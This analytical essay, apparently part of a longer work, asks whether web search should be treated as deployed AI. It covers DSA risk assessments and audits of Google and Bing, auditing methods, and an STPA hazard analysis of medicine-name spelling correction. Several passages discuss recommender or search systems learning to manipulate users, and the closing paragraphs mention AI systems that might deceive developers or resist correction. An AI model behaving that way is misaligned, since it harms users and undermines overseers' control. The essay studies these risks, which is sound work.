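A search engine has more room to steer users when the query does less to narrow the results. A search for "news" or "what to cook" has thousands of acceptable answers, so the ranking could favour one subject for weeks without seeming wrong. Search suggestions appear before the user has finished typing the query. Generated answers can propose the next question, and the versions that use a person's email or recent searches can draw on a long history. The argument about typed queries doesn't apply to Discover, Google's feed.

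Query suggestions are the most plausible way for a search engine to learn to change its users. Common queries have more click data than rare ones, so a search engine usually answers them better. If a company trained its suggestion model to maximise satisfaction over many sessions, the model could raise its score by steering people towards common queries. Much of this influence would be harmless, since someone who learns that "san francisco weather" works well has only become better at searching. It would be harmful if people gradually stopped asking about subjects with poor results.

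A search company could use the method Google applied to advertisements to test whether its suggestions change users. It would give one group the same suggestion system for several months and, each day, give it to a different group who had not used it before, then compare how varied the two groups' queries were on the same day. If the long-term users searched for a narrower range of subjects, the suggestions would have changed them. To find out whether training had favoured that change, the company would also have to compare the system with one trained only on immediate clicks.

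## What law and outside audits require of search engines

A search company can measure how its results page changes people, as Google did with advertisements, and keep the findings to itself. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act (DSA) limits that freedom by requiring companies that run the largest search engines to look for harm their services might cause, reduce it, and let outsiders check the work. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10% of the population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). National regulators and the European Commission share enforcement and coordinate their work through the Board.

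### Four duties in the Digital Services Act

Four articles matter most for search:

- Article 34: every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect, the company must assess the "systemic risks" of its service.
- Article 35: it must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks.
- Article 37: it must pay for a yearly independent audit.
- Article 40: it must give data to regulators, and to researchers whom they approve, for the study of systemic risks.

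Systemic risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's well-being. The company must consider how its recommender systems "and any other relevant algorithmic system" influence each risk. This duty therefore covers click tables such as Navboost as well as neural networks.

Two other articles directly concern ranking and personalisation. Article 38 requires companies to offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use a profile of the user. Article 27 requires companies to explain the main factors behind their recommendations, but it applies only to online platforms. The accounting firm EY, Google's auditor, didn't audit Google Search under Article 27. It did audit Google Maps, and asked Google to list "recency" among the factors behind a feed there, according to Google's *DSA Audit Implementation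 Report* (2025). Search users therefore apparently lack the legal right to an explanation that Maps users have.

### What Google and Microsoft reported

Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments* (2025) covers the year to June 2025, when Search had more than 364 million signed-in users in the EU. For each of 39 possible harms from Search, Google estimated how severe and how likely the harm would be without safeguards, then judged how well the safeguards work. The section on Search describes the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place, in words such as "elevated" and "low".

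Ranking appears there mainly as a safeguard. Google prefers to rank good pages higher rather than remove bad ones, and takes particular care with subjects such as health and money. It accepts an elevated residual risk that people who look for harmful material will find it, because it considers broad removal a greater threat to freedom of expression. When a user is clearly looking for objectionable but legal material, Google considers it right to show it.

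This position is defensible, but it reflects a choice about what a search engine is for. Coghlan and colleagues describe four possible roles: customer servant, librarian, journalist and teacher. The customer servant returns exactly what the query asks for, while the librarian tries to work out what the person really wants. Google's policy resembles the customer servant's role when a query is clear and moves towards the librarian's when it isn't. The DSA doesn't specify which role is right, and Coghlan and colleagues see a general gap between the abstract principles in law and how engineers build rankings.

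Google applies stricter rules to search suggestions than to links because the way suggestions appear may make people find them more credible. For example, it prohibits suggestions that make medically dangerous health claims. The section on Search has no separate heading for personalisation and covers saved search history under privacy.

Google says invented statements in AI Overviews are "very rare" because the software ties each answer closely to good web pages. It gives no rate in that passage, and even a low rate could produce many invented claims at this scale. If each of the 364 million users saw ten overviews a month, and one overview in 10,000 contained an invented claim, there would be 364,000 such overviews a month. Xu and colleagues later found that 7.0% of claims appeared in none of the cited pages, which is hard to reconcile with "very rare" unless Google means a much narrower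 kind of error.

The report does give figures for some other safeguards. Warnings on searches for child sexual abuse material reduced follow-on searches for it by 15%, and ranking changes cut exposure to explicit images by over 70%. Google can evidently measure the effects of some safeguards, so it could presumably publish an error rate for overviews too.

Google bases its claim that reputable studies "consistently find that Search is fair" on outside research from 2019 to 2022, before it introduced AI Overviews. One study compared five search engines and found that all except Google consistently showed results promoting conspiracy theories, which is good evidence in Google's favour. Another found that Google's top results came from more different websites than its competitors' did. Google treats this as a sign of media pluralism, although different websites can share the same view.

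Less is public about how well Bing's safeguards work. Microsoft (2025) says its classifiers, programs that sort queries and answers, can withhold a generated answer or send the user to ordinary web results instead. Microsoft tracks how often the classifiers block too much or too little, and human reviewers oversee these measurements. It applies the same "Trustworthy Search Principles" to Bing's ordinary results and its generative features.

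The Commission wasn't satisfied with Microsoft's early answers about these features, so in May 2024 it sent a legally binding request for internal documents on the Copilot chatbot in Bing and on an image generator. EUbusiness reports that the Commission suspected a breach of the DSA over invented answers, deepfakes and the automated manipulation of services in ways that could mislead voters. Withholding the information could have cost Microsoft up to 1% of its yearly worldwide revenue, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). The request shows that the DSA covers generated answers when they are part of a designated search engine.

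### What auditors and critics found lacking

EY's audit of Google's five large services for the year to May 2025 found that they complied in all material respects with 331 of 352 obligations. Its overall opinion on Search was negative because, under EU rules, one failed obligation is enough. Google objects that this all-or-nothing standard is misleading. The objection has some merit, since a failure may concern paperwork.

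The passes should be read with the same caution. EY passed Search on the risk-assessment and mitigation articles, with comments. Its main comment was that Google should record enough of its reasoning for an auditor to reproduce the risk ratings. Without that record, an auditor can confirm that staff followed a procedure, but not that a risk they rated low is low. Google says its 2025 assessment fixes this, but it completed that assessment after the audit year ended.

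Google uses a form to assess new features between yearly reports. EY also recommended that this form state whether the feature changed the service's overall risk, which seems to be the form's main purpose. The omission mattered in practice because AI Overviews reached EU users during this period.

Other companies share these weaknesses. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the audits of 21 large platforms and two search engines. Negative findings fell from 11% to 6% of obligations in a year, but the risk-assessment articles still received some of the highest numbers of comments. KPMG attributes this partly to how broadly and subjectively companies and auditors can interpret those articles.

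*From First to Second Iteration*, by the civil-society organisations Liberties and EPD, examined how companies assessed risks to elections and public debate. It found no substantive progress between the first and second sets of reports.

Regulators have also drawn on the company reports. Scott (2025), in *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks*, says the Commission and national regulators spent a year reviewing them to find the most prominent and recurrent risks. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the Board's resulting first report for covering only harm that has already occurred, although the DSA also covers foreseeable harm. It adds that readers can't tell which sources support which claims. The first objection matters a great deal for search because nobody has shown that a search engine has learned to steer its users, but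 the incentive to do so is foreseeable, and a company that waits for proof of harm would never test for steering.

Secrecy makes such criticism harder. The European Ombudsman found that the Commission had committed maladministration by presuming that it could keep one company's risk assessment confidential. She recommended that the Commission examine the document individually and release as much of it as possible.

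### Chatbots and the AI Act

In January 2026, KPMG counted only two search engines that must be audited every year, Google Search and Bing. The Commission does not appear to have designated a separate AI search product since then. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well above the threshold for designation. Designation may be difficult partly because ChatGPT both searches the web and stores material that users upload, and the DSA has different rules for search engines and for services that host content.

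Until the Commission decides, companies can have very different duties for similar answers, depending on which product shows them. Google must assess the risks of an AI Overview because it appears in Search, but the designation doesn't cover the same answer in a separate chatbot. Microsoft launched Copilot as a separate consumer service in October 2024, so reorganising products can also change which answers are covered.

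The EU's AI Act, a separate law passed in 2024, adds little for ordinary ranking. Its strictest continuing duties apply to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which don't include web search. They do include AI systems meant to influence elections or how people vote, so a ranking system built for that purpose would qualify, but one that shifted votes as a side effect probably wouldn't. Article 5 bans subliminal techniques, and purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, that seriously distort people's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. An ordinary feedback loop would hardly count as such a technique.

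More of the Act applies to generated answers. Article 50 requires providers to mark machine-written text so that software can detect it, and to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Articles 53 and 55 set duties for developers of general-purpose models such as Gemini, including safety testing for the most powerful models.

For search engines, the AI Act mostly leaves safety to the DSA. The two laws are linked in the AI Act's introductory recitals, which guide interpretation but aren't binding. Under recital 119, AI can be used to provide a search engine, as when a chatbot searches the web and combines what it finds into one answer. Under recital 118, a company that manages the risks of a model in a designated search engine as the DSA requires is presumed to have met the corresponding duties in the AI Act, unless the model poses a significant systemic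 risk that the DSA doesn't cover.

### Safety laws and competition laws

Other laws regulate search for different reasons:

| Measure | Main duties for search | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Markets Act | Don't favour own services, share search data | Competition |
| China's algorithm rules (2022) | Assess and register algorithms, offer an off switch | Both |
| UK Online Safety Act | Reduce exposure to illegal content, protect children | Safety |
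| UK digital markets regime | Follow conduct rules set for Google | Competition |
| US judgment against Google | Share data and results with rivals | Competition |

The most recent penalties were imposed under the Digital Markets Act. In July 2026, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The Law Society of Ireland's *Google fined €890 million for DMA breaches* (2026) reports that these services included shopping, hotels, transport and sports results. The complaint resembles the 2017 shopping case. A week before the fine, the Commission set out how Google must share anonymised search data with other search engines. AI chatbots that offer search can also qualify for this data under the European Commission's *Alphabet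 specification proceedings*, even if they have not been designated as very large search engines.

China's rules on algorithmic recommendation took effect in March 2022 and explicitly cover ranking and search filtering. Companies must regularly check their algorithms and let people switch off personalised results. Services able to sway public opinion must also register their algorithms with the authorities. The rules ban using algorithms to compete unfairly and manipulating the order of search results to influence public opinion. But they also require companies to promote "mainstream" values, so safety under them includes political control. An outside audit might correctly find both that a Chinese search engine obeys the rules and that its results favour the government.

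The UK's Online Safety Act, enforced by the regulator Ofcom, is narrower. It requires search companies to assess and reduce the risk that their algorithms and search suggestions lead people to illegal content, or children to harmful content. These duties mostly don't cover false but legal health advice shown to adults, so they would rarely have applied to the overviews about pancreatic cancer or liver tests.

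A separate UK regime deals with market power. The *Strategic market status investigation into Google's general search services* led the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) to designate Google in October 2025, which allows the CMA to set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA's *Google's general search and search advertising services* records early round tables with publishers, advertisers and specialised search services, the businesses that depend most directly on ranking. In January 2026, the CMA proposed requiring Google to rank results fairly and be able to show that it does, including in its generated answers. Publishers would also gain more control over the use of their pages in those answers. The designation covers AI Overviews but not the Gemini assistant. According to the CMA's *Summary of Google's oral representations*, Google agreed that Gemini should be left out, arguing that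 people use the two products for different things.

In the United States, the judgment that requires Google to share the data behind Glue also sets up a technical committee of outside experts. The committee helps decide which rivals qualify, what data they get and how to protect searchers' privacy. Its duties do not include assessing whether search results harm anyone. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked the court to suspend the data sharing in the meantime. The Justice Department and a group of states, which had sought stronger remedies, appealed in February. There appears to have been no ruling on the appeals by early October 2026.

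Competition law could make search safer indirectly, by giving people somewhere else to go, but only if they notice the harm.

### What outsiders can establish

Auditors from outside have three main sources of evidence: queries they send themselves, data that volunteers donate, and internal data from the company.

Automated queries can show what a search engine returned for a given query at a given place and time. If the auditor changes only one thing, such as the location, they can also show what difference it made. The main limit is that the auditor doesn't know how often people type each query. Suppose an auditor sends 1,000 medical questions and gets 20 dangerous answers. If people ask those 20 questions ten times a month each and the other 980 a thousand times each, 0.02% of these searches bring up a dangerous answer. If the frequencies are reversed, 67% do, even though the audit result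 is the same.

Automated accounts also don't fully behave like people. Morosini and colleagues point out that accounts following a fixed script behave with little variety, which is one reason they used a language model to control theirs.

Donated data is realistic because volunteers type their own queries, and it produced the best evidence on political filter bubbles. But recruiting people is expensive, and researchers learn only about the kinds of people who join. If one searcher in 1,000 has a particular liver condition, a panel of 1,000 would include about one such person, who might not search for it during the study. Donated data also can't show what people would have seen under another ranking, unless the researchers alter the page at random as Powermeter did.

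Only internal data can show what a company trained its models to maximise, how many people saw a bad answer, and what its own long-term experiments found. Morosini and colleagues consider platforms' own experiments the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but note that they are rare and happen only when the company chooses. Article 40 gives approved researchers a legal route to such data. The Commission's detailed rules for this route took effect in October 2025, after EY's audit year, so the published audits don't show whether it works.

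Internal access is limited mainly because researchers depend on the company to describe what data exists. They have to make specific requests, so they can't ask for the results of an experiment they have never heard of. Companies can also ask regulators to amend a request that would expose trade secrets. So far, the US antitrust trial has revealed more about Google's use of clicks than any safety report has, because the court could compel disclosure.

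Automated audits would be much more useful if Google made a modest disclosure of how often people type each query in a large sample. Auditors could then weight their results by these frequencies and estimate how many searches go wrong. To protect privacy, Google would have to leave out the rarest queries, which might identify the people who typed them.

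## Whether search should be treated as deployed AI

In 2013, Alfred Spector, then Google's head of research, put forward a "combination hypothesis" that computers would become intelligent if Google combined the technologies it already had and people kept giving feedback. Those technologies were neural networks, sentence-parsing software and the knowledge graph, a large database of facts about people, places and things.

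Members of an online forum about advanced AI then discussed whether this was safe. They more often worried about a single program that improves itself until nobody can control it. Google Search was modest by comparison, but it already learned from people in the way Spector described.

### What human feedback does for safety

The person who started the discussion thought Spector's approach looked safe because it needed people in the loop. Another participant replied that this confused two meanings of the phrase. In the military, a human in the loop can stop a weapon from firing, whereas the people in a search engine's loop are more like sensors. Someone who clicks the third link helps to train the ranking, but can't approve or reject what engineers do with that click.

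Linden's (2010) *Hybrid, not artificial, intelligence* summarises a 2010 talk at the University of Washington in which Spector had put more emphasis on partnership. He wanted computers to extend people's abilities instead of replacing them. TechRadar's *Google's Alfred Spector on voice search, hybrid intelligence and beyond* gives search suggestions and "did you mean" as examples of this hybrid intelligence. Spector said its main weakness is noise in the data, some of which is spam. A computer that learned chess from Garry Kasparov could trust almost everything he taught it, but one that learned from a million players would also learn from Spector's children, who were ten and eight.

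A reader of Linden's post doubted that this was much of a partnership. Suppose someone enters four queries and picks the three most useful of ten results each time. There are 120 ways to pick three results from ten, so the four searches have 120⁴, or about 207 million, possible paths, too many for other people's logs to cover. The reader wanted software that each person could steer during a search, as chess players do when they work with a computer. Google's method instead mostly combined many people's past behaviour to improve a single list.

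The person who started the forum discussion then defended the weaker claim that a system's power is limited if it can't work without human feedback. Others answered that a company would remove people from the process as soon as they slowed it down, or lose to a competitor that did. Search has since become somewhat less dependent on people, as language models now do part of the raters' work and newer ranking models such as RankEmbed need far less user data. People still set the goals and approve launches, but the need for users' clicks limits search less than it seemed to in 2013.

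One participant objected more generally that human values are too complex to correct through feedback, and that a sufficiently complicated system might behave well only because good behaviour was useful to it. The second point has little bearing on a click table or a spelling model, but the first applies even to simple systems, because people can't correct an error they don't notice. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (2025) argues that weaknesses in human oversight can make recommender systems more likely to fail.

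Some participants thought a nearer danger was that search would change how people perceive the world. They feared that personalised results would hide part of the web and that suggestions would push everyone towards the same phrases. One of them complained that the software had changed "gpick" to "pick" without making this obvious, so the page seemed to show real results for the original word. Another replied that more control over what one learns might lead people to learn more, and that plenty of people already lived in echo chambers. Later evidence supports the complaint about "gpick" better than the fear of filter bubbles, at least for ordinary links.

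### The argument for safety analysis

The case for treating search as a safety problem doesn't depend on its becoming the kind of AI the forum usually discussed. It goes as follows:

1. Search engines use learned systems, and billions of people rely on them.
2. Engineers optimise these systems for proxy objectives.
3. The systems affect what people believe and which information they find.
4. Ordinary product tests miss some of the resulting harm.
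5. Search engines therefore warrant safety analysis.

A critic could object that much of a search engine isn't AI. Navboost is a table, and Google's engineers design many signals by hand and can adjust them when something goes wrong. Calling the whole system intelligent may also do harm by leading people to trust it too much. According to a commentary in Communications of the ACM, people sometimes make themselves "significantly stupider" so that an algorithm seems smart.

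Engineers fit most of the hand-crafted signals in search ranking to data, and they have used deep learning alongside them since 2015. It also matters little whether search is called AI. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, says in the World Economic Forum's *What is AI?* (2022) that there is no sharp line between AI and other software. Even a thermostat perceives a temperature and acts on it, and he doesn't think it matters whether anyone calls that AI.

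A more serious objection is that engineers can adjust the signals, so they can correct a known fault without retraining a large model. But they still have to find the fault first. If faults are easy to fix, the search company has more reason to look for them, because it can act on what it finds.

The claim about proxy objectives holds even if a search engine is a tool with no goals of its own. A model trained on long clicks will favour pages that get long clicks, whatever the searcher wanted. The objection that the searcher supplies the goal, as someone using a library catalogue does, is a good answer to the idea that Google Search has intentions of its own, but it doesn't remove this problem. Peter Norvig, a research director at Google, made two related points in an interview with Communications of the ACM. People click on things by accident or against their own interests, and even millions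 of past clicks contain no information about how people will respond to a change that nobody has made yet.

Russell goes further, saying in an interview that algorithms trained to maximise clicks on social media have learned to change people so that they click more. He says that his group's mathematical models show this, and that the companies hold the information needed to check it. No one has shown that a search engine has learned to do this, but the argument for safety analysis doesn't depend on it, because a search engine can also do harm by promoting a page that people like to click but that gives them the wrong dose of a medicine.

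The claim that search influences people is well supported for access to information, because the Powermeter experiment measured this influence on real results pages. It is less well supported for beliefs, because researchers have mostly tested those effects on imitation search engines. Influence also isn't the same as harm. An encyclopedia changes beliefs too, and Russell notes that reading the *Financial Times* changes a person's preferences. The premise therefore has to be about particular bad outcomes, such as a patient delaying treatment, because a general complaint about influence would also apply to encyclopedias and newspapers.

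### Why ordinary tests can miss harm

Search companies already test their products heavily, so a critic may reasonably ask what a safety analysis would add. The answer is mainly rare, serious errors. Suppose one query in 100,000 gets a dangerous result. At a billion searches a day, that makes 10,000 dangerous results daily. But a test set of 15,000 queries, drawn at random from real searches, would have only about a 14% chance of containing even one:

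1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^15,000 ≈ 0.14

If it did contain one, and that query's rating fell from 100 to 0, the average would drop by less than 0.007 points, about one seventy-fifth of the drop from removing Wikipedia. An engineer who looked only at the average would have no reason to investigate.

Spector described the same limitation in the Communications of the ACM interview. He said developers may be confident that a learned system works well on average without knowing how well it works for certain inputs. Jeannette Wing, a computer scientist at Columbia University, explained why this differs from traditional software. For some programs, engineers can prove that a property holds for every valid input. Nobody expects a learned model to work on all possible data, so engineers have to specify the conditions they care about and test much more.

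Outside audits find some of what the companies miss. Flores, Zhang and colleagues gathered 151 audits from 33 studies of Google Search, YouTube and other services to estimate how often these services' algorithms make good and bad recommendations. The estimate is useful, but it doesn't distinguish a bad film recommendation from bad advice about insulin unless someone also grades severity.

Existing law and the press might be enough to deal with the rest. Journalists found the overviews about pancreatic cancer, courts have ruled on defamatory suggestions, and competition law is meant to let people switch to a better search engine. But all these remedies depend on someone noticing a problem, and a patient who reads about the wrong medicine may never connect the harm to the search. EU law already requires yearly risk assessments, so in Europe the dispute is more about how specific and testable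 those assessments should be.

### Is the analysis worth the effort?

The argument still needs the premise that an analysis would prevent enough harm to be worth doing, which is harder to establish than the other premises. Michael Tingley, an engineering manager at Meta, asked Spector and his co-authors how far practitioners could be expected to foresee such problems, since they often don't know where a project will lead. Chris Wiggins, a mathematician at Columbia, agreed that nobody can list every failure before a launch, but said developers can keep monitoring the product afterwards.

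Russell compares algorithms with medicines, which once had no regulator either. Fake and badly made drugs killed or injured hundreds of thousands of people, he says, before governments built a regulatory system over about a century. That system is expensive, but most people think it worthwhile. The comparison is only partly helpful, because a pill stays the same after its trial, whereas a results page can change the next day. Approving a search engine once would therefore achieve little. Search needs continuous checks, at least for queries where a mistake could injure someone.

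Some people who work on advanced AI might also object that if "AI safety" covers spelling correction, researchers and funders might drift away from harder problems. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), Russell says that his research over the previous decade focused on one such problem, how people can keep power over systems that will eventually be more powerful than they are. A company could also present routine repairs to its search engine as progress on that problem.

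No one seems to have measured whether this happens. The two kinds of work mostly need different people, since checking medicine queries calls for pharmacists and software testers. A search company can also pay for those checks from its product budget. The worry about the name is more convincing than the worry about effort. "Hazard analysis" would describe the work just as well and be less likely to mislead.

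Jeffrey Snover, a fellow of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, objects to the term "AI safety" for a different reason. He argues that it treats AI as a whole system when AI is only a component of one (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). This seems right for search. A spelling model with a given error rate can be harmless or dangerous, depending on whether the results page makes the correction obvious.

### One hazard worked through

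Safety engineers have methods for analysing whole systems. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), an older method, asks how each function of a product could fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works back to the decisions that could cause it. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022) explains that STPA, unlike FMEA, doesn't focus on failures or their likelihood. STPA therefore suits search, where an accident can happen even when every program runs as its engineers intended.

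*E-LENS* (2025) defines four basic terms. A loss is an outcome that the people concerned find unacceptable. A hazard is a state that could lead to a loss but has not yet done so. An unsafe control action is a decision or command that leads to a hazard, and a causal scenario is an explanation of how that action could come about.

Cycloserine is an antibiotic for tuberculosis, and cyclosporine suppresses the immune system. Suppose someone who has just started taking cycloserine searches for "cycloserine alcohol", and the search engine changes "cycloserine" to "cyclosporine". Alcohol can increase the risk of seizures in people taking cycloserine, but a page about cyclosporine may not mention this. The example is hypothetical, but the names are similar enough that it is worth checking whether search engines make this change.

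Here the loss is an injury, or a missed treatment, because someone acted on information about the wrong medicine. The hazard is a results page about a different medicine from the one the person typed, when the person doesn't realise it. The control action is the replacement of the query. The website 150sec lists the ways such an action can lead to a loss, which are that it is missing, wrong, mistimed or applied for too long:

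| Replacing the query | How it could lead to the hazard or another one |
|---|---|
| Missing | The software leaves "cyclosporne" alone, and the results come from a few poor pages with the same misspelling |
| Wrong | The software changes "cycloserine" to "cyclosporine" |
| Mistimed | The software corrects the name of a new medicine before engineers have added it to the vocabulary |
| Applied for too long | The replacement carries over into the person's follow-up questions |

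The noisy-channel method would probably leave "cycloserine" unchanged. Suppose people search for cyclosporine 50 times as often as cycloserine, and one in 1,000 of those looking for cyclosporine types "cycloserine" by mistake. If people looking for cycloserine type it correctly 95% of the time, the weights are 50 × 0.001 = 0.05 for cyclosporine and 0.95 for cycloserine, so the chance that the person meant cyclosporine is only 5%. A replacement would therefore point to a different fault, such as a slip model that treats the two names as too similar or a language model that gives too much weight to the more common one.

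A newly approved medicine is a harder case. If people search for a similar, established medicine 10,000 times as often, the same calculation gives a 91% chance that a search for the new name is a mistake. The software would be following its rule correctly, so engineers would have to change the rule.

People with rare conditions or new prescriptions are most at risk, because query correction assigns their medicines' names a low prior probability and they don't yet know those names well. A carer who copies a name from a label may also miss the change, but someone who has taken cycloserine for months would probably notice it.

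Google's existing control against a wrong spelling correction is a notice with a link back to the original spelling. A generated answer can draw people's attention away from the notice, and the failure then doesn't show up in the click log, as with "gpick". *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) extends STPA to the process by which developers collect data and train a model, using automatic emergency braking in a car as its test case. The extension matters for search because a new spelling model trained on such a log could learn to repeat the error.

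*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) criticises existing methods for focusing on the model and neglecting safeguards, monitoring and changes to the interface. In this case, the search engine could check each query against an official register of medicines. If the typed word is on the register, the engine could show a "did you mean" suggestion but would never replace the word automatically. A generated answer could also begin with the medicine's name and use, so that a tuberculosis patient would see at once that the text was about transplants.

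These controls can fail too. A register may omit foreign brand names, and people would learn to ignore the questions if there were too many. The register also would not protect a child who searches for "sven movie", looking for *Frozen*, if the software treated "sven" as a misspelling of "seven" and returned the violent thriller *Se7en*. Engineers would have to analyse that hazard separately.

**What to measure.** Medicine names are few enough to test exhaustively. With 5,000 names and 20 common questions about each, an automatic test would run 100,000 queries, and pharmacists would only need to review the replacements. The company could then estimate how many people are at risk each month:

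people at risk = N × r × u × h

Here N is the number of searches for medicines a month, r is the share the software wrongly replaces, u is the share of those replacements that people don't notice, and h is the share of unnoticed replacements that could affect treatment. If there are 10 million searches a month, the software wrongly replaces one in 10,000, people don't notice half of those replacements, and one in ten of the unnoticed ones could affect treatment, then 50 people a month would be at risk. Only the company knows N, and it would need a user study to estimate u. This calculation goes beyond STPA, which doesn't estimate likelihoods.

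**When to act.** Engineers should act after a single confirmed replacement of a name on the register, since a simple rule can prevent all such replacements. They would turn off automatic replacement for that name the same day and look for similar pairs. Misspelled names need a different threshold, because leaving them uncorrected is also risky. If a wrong replacement is 1,000 times as harmful as a missed correction, the software should replace a word only when the estimated probability that the replacement is correct is above 99.9%.

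The company would need to find no dangerous replacements in a random sample of about 300,000 real medicine searches to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 100,000. Software could do most of the checking by comparing the medicine in each query with the medicine named in the results.

### Published uses of these methods

No one appears to have published an STPA of a web search engine. The closest work is Liu and Dean's *Engineering a Safer Recommender System*, which examines the feedback loop in which people react to recommendations and the system learns from their reactions. It traces several widely reported failures to how recommender systems handle this loop. The analysis should also apply to search suggestions and click-trained ranking, though a recommender, unlike a search engine, has no typed query that an auditor could compare with the results.

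Others have applied STPA to machine learning more generally. *System Safety Engineering for Social and Ethical ML Risks* describes existing approaches as disjointed and of unknown effectiveness, then uses STPA in a case study of social and ethical risks. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) examines how easily STPA can be applied to AI systems and treats safety as a property of the whole system, including the people who build and use it.

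There is still little evidence that such analysis helps. *From Plane Crashes to Algorithmic Harm* reports interviews with 30 people who work on machine learning in industry. The study found that STPA and FMEA could give their risk assessments a suitable structure, but would be hard to fit into a fast-moving industry. These were first reactions, so they can't show whether using the methods would reduce harm. A search company could find out by having one team analyse medicine queries with STPA and another review them in the usual way, then comparing which dangerous errors each team found.

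### Three conclusions that don't depend on one another

"Search is deployed AI" can mean that search engines use AI in the technical sense, that they merit hazard analysis, or that they provide evidence about more capable systems. People often argue for one of these claims and then conclude another.

It is hard to dispute that search engines use AI, and this was fairly clear long before they wrote answers. *Is Google Secretly Creating an AGI?* (2007), a blog post by a researcher who had just visited the company, concluded that Google wasn't seriously trying to build a general intelligence, but accepted that it used narrow AI very successfully. *Data Science Applications* (Spector, Norvig and colleagues, 2022) uses spelling correction as its first example of what data science can do. Classifying search as AI has few practical consequences by itself, since a chess program is also AI and its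 mistakes rarely hurt anyone.

Whether search merits hazard analysis depends on the possible harm and the effort needed to prevent it. Confusing two medicines would be just as dangerous if Google replaced its neural spelling model with hand-written rules. The case for analysis is weak for film titles but strong for medicines, emergencies and voting procedures, where errors can do serious damage and experts can usually identify the right answer.

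The third conclusion is the most uncertain. Murray's *Algorithms That Change Us* quotes Russell as saying that social media algorithms "aren't particularly intelligent" but can affect the whole world because they influence billions of people. Russell treats them as a warning about what more intelligent systems might do. Search offers some evidence of this kind, mostly about companies. Google relied on clicks while its own engineers wrote that clicks were an imperfect goal, and outsiders learned the details only because of a lawsuit. Developers of more capable systems could have the same incentives to use convenient measures and keep their methods secret.

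Search provides much less evidence about whether a capable system would deceive its developers or resist correction. Google's engineers can withdraw a bad ranking change, and the ranking system does nothing to prevent this. But ranking systems don't make long-term plans of their own, so this is little evidence that people could control widely used AI systems that might make such plans.
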